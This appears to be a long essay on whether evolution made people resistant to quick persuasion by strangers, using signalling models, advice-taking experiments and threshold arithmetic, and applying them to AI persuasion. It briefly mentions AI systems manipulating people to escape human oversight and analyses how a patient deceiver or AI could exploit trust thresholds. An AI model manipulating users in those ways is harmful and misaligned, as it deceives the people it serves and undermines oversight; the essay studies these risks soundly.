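# Why people resist quick persuasion by strangers: evolutionary accounts of epistemic vigilance and what they imply for AI manipulation

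## The claim that strangers cannot quickly talk people into costly actions

According to the evolutionary argument against easy persuasion, people should be hard to talk into important actions in a short conversation with someone they have no reason to trust. Ancestors who gave in easily would have lost food, allies or safety to liars, so natural selection would have worked against the trait. The argument comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because a chatbot can hold many conversations at once, and people who study its risks want to know how much it could persuade someone to do in any one of them.

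In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argues on evolutionary grounds that we should not expect people to change their important actions easily after "short interactions with untrusted parties". Her essay draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, though she warns that it does not necessarily represent his views. In the introduction she makes a broader claim, that an untrusted party should have no easy way to manipulate a human at all, however long the contact or trivial the action. The narrower claim is easier to defend and test. Her one-sentence reason for it is that the ancestral environment probably selected strongly both for skill at manipulating others and for avoiding manipulation, so few easy wins should remain. She leaves out steps that readers would have to supply to assess the argument.

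Barnes used it to doubt a rather extreme possibility. She imagined a charismatic AI avatar talking to a person who knows beforehand that it may lie, and asked whether it could have an even chance of becoming, for the next few days, the source that person trusts most. She put at 15% the chance that this would become technically possible at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods, and called her figures "very made-up numbers". (She gave twice that chance to AI companions and assistants that win people over through prolonged use, which an argument about short exchanges does not touch.)

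If the argument is sound, it limits what an AI system can achieve in one conversation. The harms described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include criminals using AI to manipulate people into harmful decisions, and AI systems manipulating people to escape human oversight. Neither the criminals nor the AI systems could rely on persuading a chosen target in one conversation. The total damage could still be large, because a method that works on only one person in a thousand would produce a thousand victims in a million calls.

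### What the claim covers

The claim covers a stranger who telephones, says he works in your bank's fraud department, and urges you to empty your savings into a "safe" account before the evening. It doesn't cover a passer-by who gives you directions to the station. If she is wrong you lose ten minutes, and she gains nothing by lying, so following her directions doesn't show that you are gullible.

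*Testimony* is any claim a person receives from someone else instead of observing or inferring it, such as a neighbour's report that the shop is shut. *Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. A colleague who talks you into taking the earlier train has persuaded you, whether she showed you the timetable or invented a strike. Inventing the strike would also be *manipulation*, which is persuasion that works by deceiving people or getting round their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws much the same boundary. It also separates out coercion, which works by forcibly restricting a person's options. A mugging is therefore not evidence of how easily people are persuaded, however quickly the victim hands over a wallet.

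The line between manipulation and honest argument is blurry in practice. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, gives the example of someone who uses facts selectively to support a case, where every statement may be true but the overall picture is still misleading. The evolutionary argument does not depend on a sharp line, because a listener often cannot tell honest strangers from dishonest ones in advance. Whatever caution protects her from someone posing as a bank employee will also make a real bank employee harder to believe.

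*Compliance* is doing what someone asks, whether or not one's beliefs have changed. A pedestrian who gives a street fundraiser two pounds to get past him has complied, but may still think the charity is useless.

An *unfamiliar party* is a person or system with which the listener has no history of dealings and for which no trusted source has vouched. A plumber you found through a leaflet is unfamiliar, but one your sister has used for years is not, even if you have never met him. A *short exchange* lasts from seconds to about an hour, with no earlier or later contact that builds trust, so a single doorstep sales pitch counts but the first of ten weekly visits does not. A *costly action* is one that would seriously harm the person's own interests if the message behind it were false. Handing your car keys to a man who says he is the hotel valet is therefore a costly action even if he is telling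 the truth, because you could lose the car if he were lying.

### The argument in four premises

With the missing steps supplied, the argument runs as follows.

1. Ancestors met people who gained by misleading them, and acting on a false message was costly.
2. Natural selection could adjust how readily people act on messages without destroying the benefits of communication.
3. The resulting disposition asks for more evidence when the source is unfamiliar and the action costly.
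4. Present-day situations, including conversations with AI systems, offer the cues to which the disposition responds.

Therefore no easy, general method exists for quickly persuading people into costly actions.

The fullest support for the first premise comes from Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, who gave that name to the mental processes by which people check communicated information and its source before relying on it. They argue that listeners want information that is true and relevant, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener and do best by choosing whatever message will produce it, true or false. People's interests often overlap, they note, but rarely coincide exactly. They allow for exceptions, such as parents teaching their own children, and add that a speaker who could get the same result either way might do better with the truth,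 since it is generally easier to manage. The premise therefore requires only that lying benefited speakers often enough, and harmed listeners enough, for selection to favor checking, even if our ancestors did not live among habitual liars.

Premise 2 has to rule out the crude defence of ignoring everybody, which can protect an animal from liars but would make humans give up most of what they learn. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, explains that senders and receivers must both benefit on average, or one side will evolve to stop sending or stop listening. Humans plainly still do both, so Sperber and his co-authors conclude that people must calibrate their trust well enough to benefit from communication. This inference from the outcome is looser than it may look. People whose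 filter does well on average could still make some very harmful mistakes, and the filter could fail badly against a rare kind of message.

Premise 3 therefore needs its own support, because it claims that the filter is stricter when a stranger asks for something costly. As an action becomes more costly for the listener, a mistake does more harm and a liar often has more to gain, so lies should be more common where they do the most damage. Sperber and colleagues compare listening to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians monitor one another's paths without noticing and pay more attention when somebody barges through. They also expect people to put almost no effort into checking a claim that has no consequences for them. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviewed experiments and concluded that people check messages against what they already believe and adjust their trust to the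 speaker's competence and benevolence. Listeners start with little evidence of either quality in a stranger.

The last premise is about the present, and it is the one new technology threatens most directly. A disposition that evolved for dealing with other people may fail when the cues it relies on are missing or easy to fake. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts Mercier's view for human speakers, who risk their reputations when they assert something confidently, but questions whether it applies to machines, which can sound just as confident without that risk.

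The conclusion depends on the words "easy" and "general". An easy method needs no long preparation or inside knowledge of the target, and a general one works on most people. Barnes expected the most charismatic humans to achieve a great deal when they have lots of time with a person and lots of information about him, which is consistent with the conclusion. So is a fraudster who empties one account after forty failed calls. A script that emptied the accounts of half the people who heard it would refute the conclusion. There is a wide range of success rates between these two cases, and the argument does not cover it because it predicts a direction but no number. This is a real weakness, because unless its defenders say in advance what rate would count against them, they can dismiss almost any successful technique as not easy enough.

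### Two stronger claims

People can resist persuasion and still be wrong, sometimes because they resist it. Mercier's example in the interview is vaccination. He says that a few per cent of people in every society have staunchly opposed it since inoculation began in Britain, but that their reasons vary from place to place, with some citing autism and others sterility. He takes this to mean that the reluctance comes first, from an intuition that nobody should put something related to a disease into a healthy baby, and that people come up with the reasons afterwards. If he is right, these people hold a mistaken belief that no stranger talked them into, and good advice from doctors has failed to change it.

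Mercier denies that humans are "strongly gullible", by which he means prone to accept harmful messages through undue deference. This is a claim about people in general, so it allows for many individuals being deceived. He argues that shoppers who respond to a tiny discount or a better position on the shelf are not gullible, because they are choosing between near-identical brands of toothpaste and lose nothing either way. A *Book Review* of his *Not Born Yesterday* on the website Traditions of Conflict agrees, but adds that manipulators can exploit this responsiveness. Both points seem right. A small nudge can bring a company large sales without costing any one customer much, so advertising revenue is poor evidence about whether people can be talked into costly actions.

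### How researchers measure persuasion

Some people would sign a petition or change their minds without being persuaded, so researchers randomly assign participants either to hear a persuasive message or to join a control group that does not, and take the difference between the groups as the effect. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), UK adults talked for about seven minutes on average with an AI system that tried to get them to sign a real petition, while a control group talked with an AI system about a neutral subject. In the second of the paper's two experiments, the persuasion group was 19.7 percentage points (pp) more likely to sign. Percentage points measure the gap between two percentages. If 10% of a control group and 30% of a persuasion group signed, the effect would be 20pp, even though the signing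 rate would have tripled.

The size of an effect also depends on what the control group gets. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the control group read cards that favoured one side. The results therefore measure what a conversation with an AI system adds to slanted reading material, which is a harder test than comparing the conversation with small talk.

The choice of outcome also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes by asking participants how far they supported the petition, on a seven-point scale, and measured behaviour by recording whether they went to another website, entered their name and email address and signed. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A moderate correlation could go undetected with only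 15 data points, so this does not show that opinions and actions are unrelated, but it does make a study of opinions alone an unsafe guide to what people will do. Barnes had raised this concern in 2021, noting that a question asked straight after the conversation captures a short-term answer and that people do not always believe what they profess. She suggested that some professed beliefs work more like badges of group membership and have little influence on action.

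Neither measure captures costly action. Hackenburg and his co-authors describe the behaviours they recorded as relatively low-cost, and in their first experiment the conversation raised the average donation by eight pence. Akbulut and her co-authors let British participants in their public policy experiments give up a bonus of at most £3, and explain that the sums stay small because researchers cannot ethically cause real harm to the people they study. Such experiments can show that a few minutes with a machine will change an opinion, win a signature or extract a small sum. These results are compatible with the evolutionary argument, because none of those outcomes would seriously hurt anyone if the message were false. Evidence on costly actions has to come largely from elsewhere, and a good deal of it comes from fraud.

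## Why natural selection would favour listeners who discount strangers

Many animals could gain by sending false signals, so biologists have had to explain why other animals pay attention to signals at all. Their explanation is the main theoretical support for the argument's first two premises, that deception was a regular danger for our ancestors and that natural selection could adjust how readily they acted on messages.

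### Why animals respond to signals

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 and 1984 that animals signal to influence one another, more like advertisers than like people sharing information. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, illustrates the idea with a dog that bares its teeth. A bite tends to follow bared teeth, so other dogs do well to back off when they see them. Once they back off, a weak dog can bare its teeth to win a quarrel it would lose in a fight. But if weak dogs do this too often, dogs that ignore bared teeth will start to do better than dogs that retreat.

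This reasoning underlies Mercier's condition that senders and receivers must both gain on average. In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he compares a species surrounded by useless or harmful signals to cave animals that lose their sight because eyes are no use in the dark. Hearing would likewise be no use to a species if most of what it heard was lies.

Noble tested the condition with a simple game. One animal knows whether there is food nearby and can call. Another doesn't know and can come over. Each action slightly lowers the fitness of the animal that takes it. If there is food, the second animal's coming also affects the fitness of both, and Noble varied these effects from heavy losses to heavy gains. For each of 121 combinations, he ran 25 simulations in which a population of 100 animals evolved for 500 generations. Calls carried reliable information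 only where both animals stood to gain. Populations that began entirely honest and trusting did not stay that way when the animals' interests conflicted. In a version where calls could vary in strength, however, communication appeared and disappeared repeatedly when the conflict was mild.

The result supports the idea that listeners stop listening when it doesn't benefit them, but it is limited evidence about humans. Noble's callers neither gain nor lose if others come when there is no food, so none of them benefits from a false call. The conflict of interest is also the same for every pair in a population. A human listener hears from some people who wish her well and some who don't, often without knowing which is which, so she needs a better strategy than listening to everyone or to no one.

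Enemies can still communicate if the signal is hard to fake. Mercier's example is stotting, in which a gazelle that has seen a pack of wild dogs jumps up and down on the spot. A sick or injured gazelle can't do this, so the jumping is good evidence that the gazelle would outrun the dogs, and both sides avoid a pointless chase. Observations of Thomson's gazelles fit this account, since wild dogs tended to pick out the animals that stotted less.

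Speech offers no such guarantee. A liar can say "I'm calling from your bank" as easily as a bank employee can. For listeners to benefit from speech, something other than the effort of producing it has to separate true messages from false ones.

### Whether humans started out gullible

Dawkins and Krebs expected manipulation and resistance to escalate together. As Hurd describes their view, signallers evolve almost hypnotic displays that make receivers act against their own interests, while receivers evolve more and more "sales resistance". Applied to humans, this arms race suggests that our ancestors were credulous and that their descendants gradually became harder to fool.

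Mercier thinks the reverse happened, and that humans started out wary and became more open. Other great apes communicate much less than we do and, he says, trust each other's messages much less. A chimpanzee will generally take no notice if you point to show it where something is. Mercier assumes that our last common ancestor with chimpanzees was more like them than like us, though he admits that this is a hypothesis. Checking messages allowed humans to become more open, because an animal that can tell good messages from bad ones no longer has to ignore them all. This is why he renamed epistemic vigilance *open vigilance*.

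Noble's models give him some support. Costly signalling contests never evolved in them, and simulated listeners required costly signals only when they had little to gain from responding. As their gain grew, they accepted less costly ones. Noble adds that this doesn't refute Krebs and Dawkins, because their prediction was about conflicts of interest, and under conflict his simulated animals stopped signalling altogether.

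The chimpanzee evidence is weaker than the example suggests. In *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012) had an experimenter point at the object she wanted an animal to fetch, and reported that dogs understood the request but chimpanzees did not. A reply, *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, lists apes that did follow such requests, including Gua, an infant chimpanzee who closed doors when someone pointed and told her to.

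Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, tested nine chimpanzees in a sanctuary. Each chose between two boxes, one of which held the tools needed to reach some grapes. When the experimenter only pointed and looked, the chimpanzees chose correctly 53% of the time, about chance. When she also called the animal by name and made the grunts that chimpanzees make over food, they chose correctly 73% of the time. When she grunted and looked but didn't point, the figure was 46%.

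If the chimpanzees had distrusted the pointing, it isn't obvious why hearing their names would have made them follow it. Melis and colleagues think that chimpanzees looking for food pay little attention to others unless they are competitors. That is compatible with Mercier's broader picture, since an animal that seldom learns anything useful from others has little reason to watch them. But it suggests that our ancestors were more indifferent than suspicious. The responses of nine captive animals to a human are also weak evidence of how our ancestors treated one another.

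If evolution added checking to a gullible mind, we would expect a listener who is too tired or distracted to check what she hears to believe it, whereas if openness depends on checking, we would expect her to ignore it. Experiments with distracted listeners, which supporters of default trust rely on, therefore bear on the evolutionary question too.

The *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* suggests that vigilance has encouraged more elaborate deception, in an arms race that doesn't require gullible ancestors. It cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh's account of shamans, who compete to convince others that they can influence the invisible forces behind illness or bad luck. Their audiences are hard to impress, so the performances become more extravagant. This seems right, and it means that selection for wary listeners doesn't guarantee that they are ahead of deceivers at any given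 time. But a shaman in a small community performs for his neighbours, so his success mainly shows what a deceiver can do with a reputation and plenty of time.

### When it pays to act on a message

How much caution should selection favour? Suppose a listener gains *g* by acting on a message that turns out to be true, loses *c* by acting on one that turns out to be false, and gets nothing if she does nothing. If *p* is the probability that the message is true, then acting on it brings her, on average,

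*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is more than zero only when

*p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*).

When the loss equals the gain, the threshold is 0.5, and she should act on anything more likely true than false. Suppose a stranger asks to borrow £900 from her and promises to pay back £1,000. She stands to gain £100 or lose £900, so *c* = 9*g* and the threshold is 0.9. She should refuse even if she thinks there is an 80% chance that he will pay.

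This supports premise 3 more firmly, because the confidence a listener needs rises with the harm a mistake would do, even if liars are no more common when the stakes are high. If liars are more common when the stakes are high, *p* falls as the threshold rises, which strengthens the case for refusing.

The same rule can also favour listeners who do no checking at all. In Noble's simulation, where food was present half the time, listeners in some populations always came, whether or not anyone had called. He named this strategy "blind optimism" and found that it was stable when the food was worth more than twice the cost of coming. If food were present only a tenth of the time, it would have to be worth more than ten times the cost. Both figures follow from the formula, where *c* is the cost of coming and *g* is the value of the food minus that cost. So selection can produce behaviour that looks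 much like gullibility when missing a real message does far more harm than responding to a false alarm.

A further weakness is that the speaker often supplies the figure for *g*. A man who claims to work in your bank's fraud department says that thieves will empty your account tonight unless you move the money. Moving it will save your savings if he is honest and lose them if he is lying, so the gain now equals the loss and the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.5. He has lowered it just by telling a more frightening story. A sensible listener would lower *p* as the story became more convenient for the person telling it, but the formula doesn't require this.

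### Cautious beliefs and cautious actions

The psychologists Haselton and Buss (2000) proposed in *Error Management Theory* that evolution builds such thresholds into the mind as biases. Nobody can minimise both false alarms and missed detections, so when one kind of mistake has regularly done more harm than the other, selection should favour a mind that leans towards the less harmful kind, even if it makes more mistakes overall. Engineers design fire alarms on the same principle. Johnson (2013) gives the example that we sometimes mistake sticks for snakes but rarely snakes for sticks, and reports that researchers in several disciplines reached the idea independently.

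One of Haselton and Buss's predictions, that women would underestimate men's commitment, concerns persuasion directly. A man who wants sex can pretend to want a lasting relationship, and an ancestral woman who believed him might have had to raise a child alone. Doubting a sincere man might only have prompted him to show his commitment more often. In their first study, with 217 undergraduates, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while men rated other men at 3.96. But the questions were all worded in terms of avoiding commitment, and the men may have been flattering their own sex. Haselton and Buss addressed the wording in a second study, which they report replicated the bias.

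Error management theory also predicts that men will read too much into a woman's smile, because for them a missed opportunity was the worse mistake. So the theory doesn't favour scepticism as such. It supports caution towards strangers only if believing a lie did more harm than missing a truth, which is true by definition for actions that require a sacrifice.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, point out that cautious behaviour doesn't require a biased belief. The woman who refuses to lend £900 may be right that the stranger has an 80% chance of repaying her, and refuse because of the stakes. Selection would need to distort her estimate only if something stopped her from forming accurate beliefs and acting on them sensibly. McKay and Efferson also show that observers can't infer the cause of cautious behaviour from the behaviour alone. A cautious person may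 exaggerate the size of the possible loss, the chance that she is in a situation where it could happen, or the chance that it will happen.

If the threshold applies to actions, it is also one reason a person's opinions can change without her behaviour changing. A chatbot could raise her confidence in a claim from 0.4 to 0.8 without changing what she does with her savings, if her threshold for moving them is 0.9.

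There is some evidence that people discount others' views even when little is at stake. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that people in experiments on advice typically move only 20% to 30% of the way from their own estimate to somebody else's. One explanation is that they know the reasons for their own view but not for the other person's. To test this, Trouche and colleagues asked participants to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them each answer again beside another participant's. On one or two questions, they secretly switched the labels, so that the participant's own answer appeared as advice and the other answer appeared as theirs. People who missed the switch still favoured the number they took to be their own, even though any reasons they had supported the other one. Time pressure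 did not reduce the effect.

The researchers call this *vigilant conservatism*, an evolved tendency to discount what others say unless there are signs that it is reliable. Discounting hurt the participants here, because the advice on the unaltered questions in the first experiment was the correct figure. But participants may also have wanted to look consistent, which would lead them to stick with whatever answer was labelled as theirs. The task also gave the other person no motive to lie, so the result is consistent with an evolved default but doesn't show that the danger of deception produced it.

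### What a track record is worth

The threshold is how confident a listener needs to be, and she can become more confident by checking what someone says over time. Monkeys appear to do something like this. Sperber and colleagues describe experiments in which vervet and rhesus monkeys stopped acting on the alarm calls of an individual that had given a series of false ones, although they caution that the monkeys may simply have come to treat the calls as noise.

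Suppose you think it equally likely that a new acquaintance is honest or a deceiver. An honest person in this example always tells the truth, while a deceiver does so 70% of the time to avoid arousing suspicion. If you check one claim and find it true, the probability that she is honest rises to 1 / (1 + 0.7), or about 0.59. After *n* confirmed truths it is

1 / (1 + 0.7ⁿ),

which after ten comes to about 0.97. If you assume that a deceiver would certainly lie when finally asking for something costly, this is also the probability that her request is genuine, and you can compare it with the threshold.

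| Loss if false, compared with gain if true | Threshold | Confirmed truths needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 times | 0.75 | 4 |
| 9 times | 0.9 | 7 |
| 99 times | 0.99 | 13 |

None of a stranger's claims have been confirmed, and she starts at 0.5, so she fails every row of the table. This is the best reason to expect familiarity to matter. It doesn't require a dislike of outsiders, since you would treat a cousin the same way if you knew nothing about his honesty.

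An honest caller you don't know can't earn your trust just by saying many true things in five minutes. Most of what you can confirm on the spot, such as your own address or the name of your bank, a prepared liar would also know. If honest and dishonest callers are equally likely to know your address, hearing it doesn't help you tell them apart. True statements are evidence of honesty only if a deceiver would have been likely to get them wrong or lie about them, and checking those usually takes longer than a short exchange.

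The last row of the table should be a little worrying. Thirteen small truths are enough to justify a risk of 99 to 1 only because the calculation assumes a careless deceiver, who lies 30% of the time from the start. A patient deceiver tells the truth every time until the last step. Until then her record is identical to an honest person's, so the probability that she is honest stays at 0.5 however many truths she tells. After ten truths, a listener who assumed a careless deceiver would put that probability at 0.97, which is far too high.

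People's main protection against patient deceivers is the time such deception takes. Someone who must spend months being truthful and helpful to one target can't cheat many people, and the reward has to be large enough to justify the effort. An AI system that builds a track record with millions of users at once would not face the same limit.

### When talk is cheap

People often act on what strangers tell them, so a stranger's words must carry some information. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of how much a listener can learn from someone whose interests differ from hers, when he can say anything without penalty and she can't check it.

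A mechanic knows how much of your car's exhaust system needs replacing, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). As far as you know, every value is equally likely. You want to replace exactly as much as necessary, but he wants you to replace somewhat more. The extra amount, *b*, is his bias, and you know how large it is. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the amount you replace and the amount that person wanted replaced.

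He can't credibly give you an exact figure. If you believed him when he said 0.5, he would say it when the truth was 0.4, and you would learn to discount it. He may still be able to tell you something vaguer. Suppose he says "a little" when the true figure is below some boundary *a*, and "a lot" when it is above. On hearing "a little" your best guess is the middle of the lower range, *a*/2, and on hearing "a lot" it is (1 + *a*)/2. For the arrangement to hold, a mechanic whose true figure is exactly *a* must not care which he says, so his preferred amount, *a* + *b*, has to lie halfway between your two guesses. This gives

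*a* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3. You replace 15% of the system when he says "a little" and 65% when he says "a lot", and he has no reason to deceive you about which applies. The boundary falls as his bias grows, reaching zero at *b* = 1/4. At that point he would not prefer to say "a little" for any figure, so your best response is to ignore him completely.

What I find striking about the result is how little conflict it takes.

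A mechanic who wants you to replace more of a system than necessary still wants you to replace more when more needs replacing. But his word becomes useless once he wants you to replace a quarter of the system beyond what needs replacing. So our ancestors could have benefited from disregarding a stranger's unsupported word even when they and the stranger wanted much the same thing.

The model describes ideal listeners and doesn't establish that real ones behave this way. It also leaves out most of what makes human conversation informative. The mechanic knows that you could ask another garage, or tell your friends if he cheated you. Such penalties keep some speakers honest, and the philosopher Kourken Michaelian attributes the reliability of communication mainly to honest speakers and less to vigilant listeners. The penalties are weak in a short exchange with someone you can't identify or find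 again, so the model fits that situation better.

### Did our ancestors meet enough strangers?

Selection can only shape how people respond to situations their ancestors encountered. The *Book Review* of Mercier's work notes that we did not evolve amid frequent messages from competing strangers through mass media. Foragers may rarely have dealt with strangers at all. This is hard to settle from what they left behind, because a stone tool that archaeologists trace to a distant quarry may have passed through a chain of people who knew each other. Foragers living today show how contact between bands can work, but many of them have farmers and traders as neighbours, which earlier foragers did not.

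Some researchers draw conclusions from how people treat strangers now. *Are Humans Too Generous?* describes two puzzling kinds of generosity. People tip in restaurants abroad that they will never visit again, and in the dictator game they share real money with an anonymous stranger who can't repay them. One explanation is that generosity evolved through competition between groups. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* offers another, that people are trying not to alienate someone who might become a profitable partner, and cites evidence that they give less when their privacy seems more secure.

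If the second explanation is right, being open with a stranger can be worth the risk, because refusing a small favour saves you little and may lose you an ally. When the possible gain is nine times the possible loss, the threshold rule favours acting on anything with more than a 10% chance of being true. Tips and shares of an experimenter's money are small, so this is compatible with caution when more is at stake. The same disposition could produce both kindness to strangers in small matters and refusal in large ones.

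A tendency to discount strangers could have evolved even if our ancestors rarely met any. Members of a band lied to each other, and some were more reliable than others, so selection could have favoured people who kept track of who had earned their trust. These people would place little trust in a stranger over anything important, because a stranger had no record.

That reply depends on where the listener starts. The worked example began at even odds, but someone who had spent her life among mostly honest people might start at 0.95, already above the 0.9 threshold before the stranger had proved anything. Evolutionary theory doesn't determine the starting point, and I don't think we can work it out just from how harmful each kind of mistake is.

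### Could selection have done it, or could people simply learn?

Selection also requires inherited differences. If everyone had inherited the same degree of trust, no amount of deception could have changed it. Differences in overall trustfulness would not have been enough to produce the pattern in premise 3, that people adjust their caution to the speaker and the stakes. If selection could have altered only a general level of trust, the result would have been a compromise, with people too trusting of dangerous requests and too wary of harmless ones.

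Sperber and colleagues consider it likely that vigilance evolved alongside human communication, but they offer no direct evidence of the inherited differences this would have required. Measuring such differences today wouldn't settle the question, because strong selection tends to remove the variation it acts on. Defenders of the evolutionary account can at best point to biases that do seem to depend on the other person. Haselton and Buss predicted that men would stop overestimating women's sexual interest when the woman was their sister, and they report a condition in which the bias disappears. If selection could adjust that judgement to the person concerned, it could perhaps have done the same for trust. But men may also judge their sisters differently because they have had years to learn how they behave.

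Learning is the more serious rival explanation, because it could produce the whole pattern. A child who is hurt by a few lies, watches her parents deal with salesmen and hears stories about swindlers could grow up wary when people ask a lot of her, without having inherited a specific tendency to be wary. Sperber and colleagues themselves say that social life provides plenty of material from which vigilance can develop. The adults in Trouche and colleagues' experiments had had decades of such material, so we can't tell from their reluctance to take advice whether they were born with it.

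Whether people learn or inherit their caution may not matter much to whether a stranger could quickly talk someone out of his savings. It matters more for how widely the conclusion applies. Learned caution should vary with experience, and someone from a town where nobody locks the door might have very little of it. It could also improve within a few years as people became used to a new kind of fraud. An inherited disposition should be more uniform, but natural selection would need many generations to adjust it if a new kind of speaker did not give the cues it relied on.

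## How people check what they are told

Psychologists can study the mental processes behind people's caution, whether that caution is inherited or learned. If Premise 3 is right, a listener will want more evidence when she doesn't know the speaker and when acting on the message could hurt her. Researchers have learned a good deal about how people respond to different speakers, but much less about whether people check more carefully when a mistake would harm them more.

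### Understanding a message without accepting it

Sperber and colleagues treat understanding a claim and accepting it as separate processes. In their example, a drunk stops you to say that a white elephant is waiting round the corner, and you understand him but don't believe him. A speaker wants listeners to understand him and also to think or act accordingly, and he can succeed at one while failing at the other.

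Understanding a speaker does require some openness. In another of their examples, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies that Joan has money. Andy had thought Joan was an underpaid junior academic. To fit that belief, Barbara's reply would have to mean only that Joan has some money, which would hardly be worth saying. So he works out what would be worth saying if it were true, which is that Joan can easily afford champagne. He has taken Barbara seriously enough to understand her, but he can still decide that she is wrong.

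According to Sperber and his co-authors, checking starts when understanding does. Hearing someone speak sets off both processes, which run side by side, and either can cut the other short. (Daniel Gilbert's experiments on automatic belief are the best-known evidence for the opposite view, that people accept a statement first and check it afterwards, if at all.)

The comparison with pedestrians in a crowd is meant to show why constant checking need not be exhausting or unfriendly. People can stroll along without worrying about collisions only because everyone else is watching too. Similarly, a speaker who expects listeners to check has less to gain by lying, which is partly why listeners can safely believe most of what they hear.

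We can't tell whether people are checking just by watching them believe each other. The theory is also a little too easy to defend, since whenever people believe something easily, its supporters can say that vigilance was low because nothing seemed wrong. Sperber and his co-authors wanted to draw existing ideas together into a topic for research, and they did not argue for each idea in detail. The theory needs support from experiments that give people a reason for doubt, either a surprising message or an unreliable speaker.

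### Comparing a claim with one's own beliefs

*Plausibility checking* means comparing a claim with what you already believe and discounting it when the two conflict. Sperber and colleagues think that this takes little extra effort, because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and your friend Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know that doctors train for many years, so you notice the conflict without looking for it. You must then either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor, and you will probably give up whichever belief you hold less firmly. If a stranger had told you Gil's age, you could easily resolve the conflict by doubting the stranger.

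Experiments on advice measure how far people move when somebody disagrees with them. A participant answers a numerical question, sees another person's answer and may then revise her own. Researchers calculate the weight she gives to the advice as

weight = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|.

Suppose you guess that life expectancy in Brazil is 60 years, see that someone else said 70, and change your answer to 62. You have moved two of the ten years toward the other answer, so you gave the advice a weight of 0.2. The weight would be 0 if you ignored the advice, 0.5 if you split the difference, and 1 if you adopted the other answer.

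*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured the weight people gave advice in three studies and found that they discounted it relative to their own opinions. In the life-expectancy experiments by Trouche and colleagues, the average weight was 0.23 in the first experiment and between 0.16 and 0.20 in the other three. On the questions where the experimenters had secretly switched the labels, so that the "advice" was really the participant's own earlier answer, the average weight was 0.39 in the first experiment and between 0.22 and 0.29 in the others.

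The figure of 0.39 may reflect repetition. In the first experiment, the "advice" was a number the participant had entered a few minutes before, while the number labelled as her own was one she had not entered. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, and Trouche and colleagues suspect that this drew participants towards the familiar number. If they are right, a stranger could become slightly more persuasive just by repeating a claim.

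Average weights can also hide large differences between people. *Seeking advice*, a paper on how people sample opinions, notes that people combine their own estimate with someone else's only some of the time. An average weight of 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, or that half the participants moved halfway and the rest ignored it. In Trouche and colleagues' last experiment, the average weight on the switched questions was 0.22 but the median was 0, so at least half of the participants didn't move at all and some of the others moved a long way. Those who moved a long way matter more than the average to someone who needs only a few victims.

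A bigger gap in this defence is that a listener can't compare a claim with a belief she doesn't have. Trouche and colleagues cite experiments by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) in which people who had not yet formed an opinion used other people's opinions with little bias. You may have firm views about giving your savings to a stranger, but you probably have none about how a bank protects an account that thieves have broken into. A caller who keeps to how the bank protects accounts for as long as possible will meet less resistance.

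### When it makes sense to discount advice

Suppose that your estimate and a stranger's are equally accurate, and that your errors are independent and average out to zero. Call the average squared error of each estimate 1. If you give the stranger's estimate a weight of *w*, your average squared error becomes

(1 − *w*)² + *w*².

Suppose you and another person make independent, unbiased estimates of the same quantity, each with a mean squared error of 1. If you ignore the other estimate, your error stays at 1, and if you average the two, it falls to 0.5. Giving the other estimate a weight of only 0.25 reduces your error to about 0.63, so a fairly stubborn listener still gets three quarters of the possible benefit.

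Now suppose that a fraction *q* of strangers want to mislead you, and that they shift their estimates by *B* times the size of a typical honest error. The best weight is then

*w* = 1 / (2 + *qB*²).

If one stranger in eight lies by shifting his estimate by four times a typical error, *qB*² is 2 and the best weight to give a stranger's estimate is 0.25. So the discounting that psychologists observe would suit someone who lived among that many liars and had to treat all strangers alike. That person could do better still by checking plausibility and rejecting only the wildest estimates.

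The participants in the life-expectancy experiments had no such liars to fear, though, and someone whose estimate was eight years out and who moved it a fifth of the way towards the correct figure would still have been more than six years out. An expert's estimate deserves more than half the weight, so splitting the difference isn't always the right standard. But according to *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, people give advice too little weight even in studies where researchers can work out the right weight, including Yaniv and Kleinberger's.

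Another chapter of the same thesis, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, argues that participants would earn more in the laboratory if they took more advice, but that trusting people too much outside it can have very bad results. This seems a fair defence of discounting one stranger's advice, which loses them little and could prevent a serious mistake.

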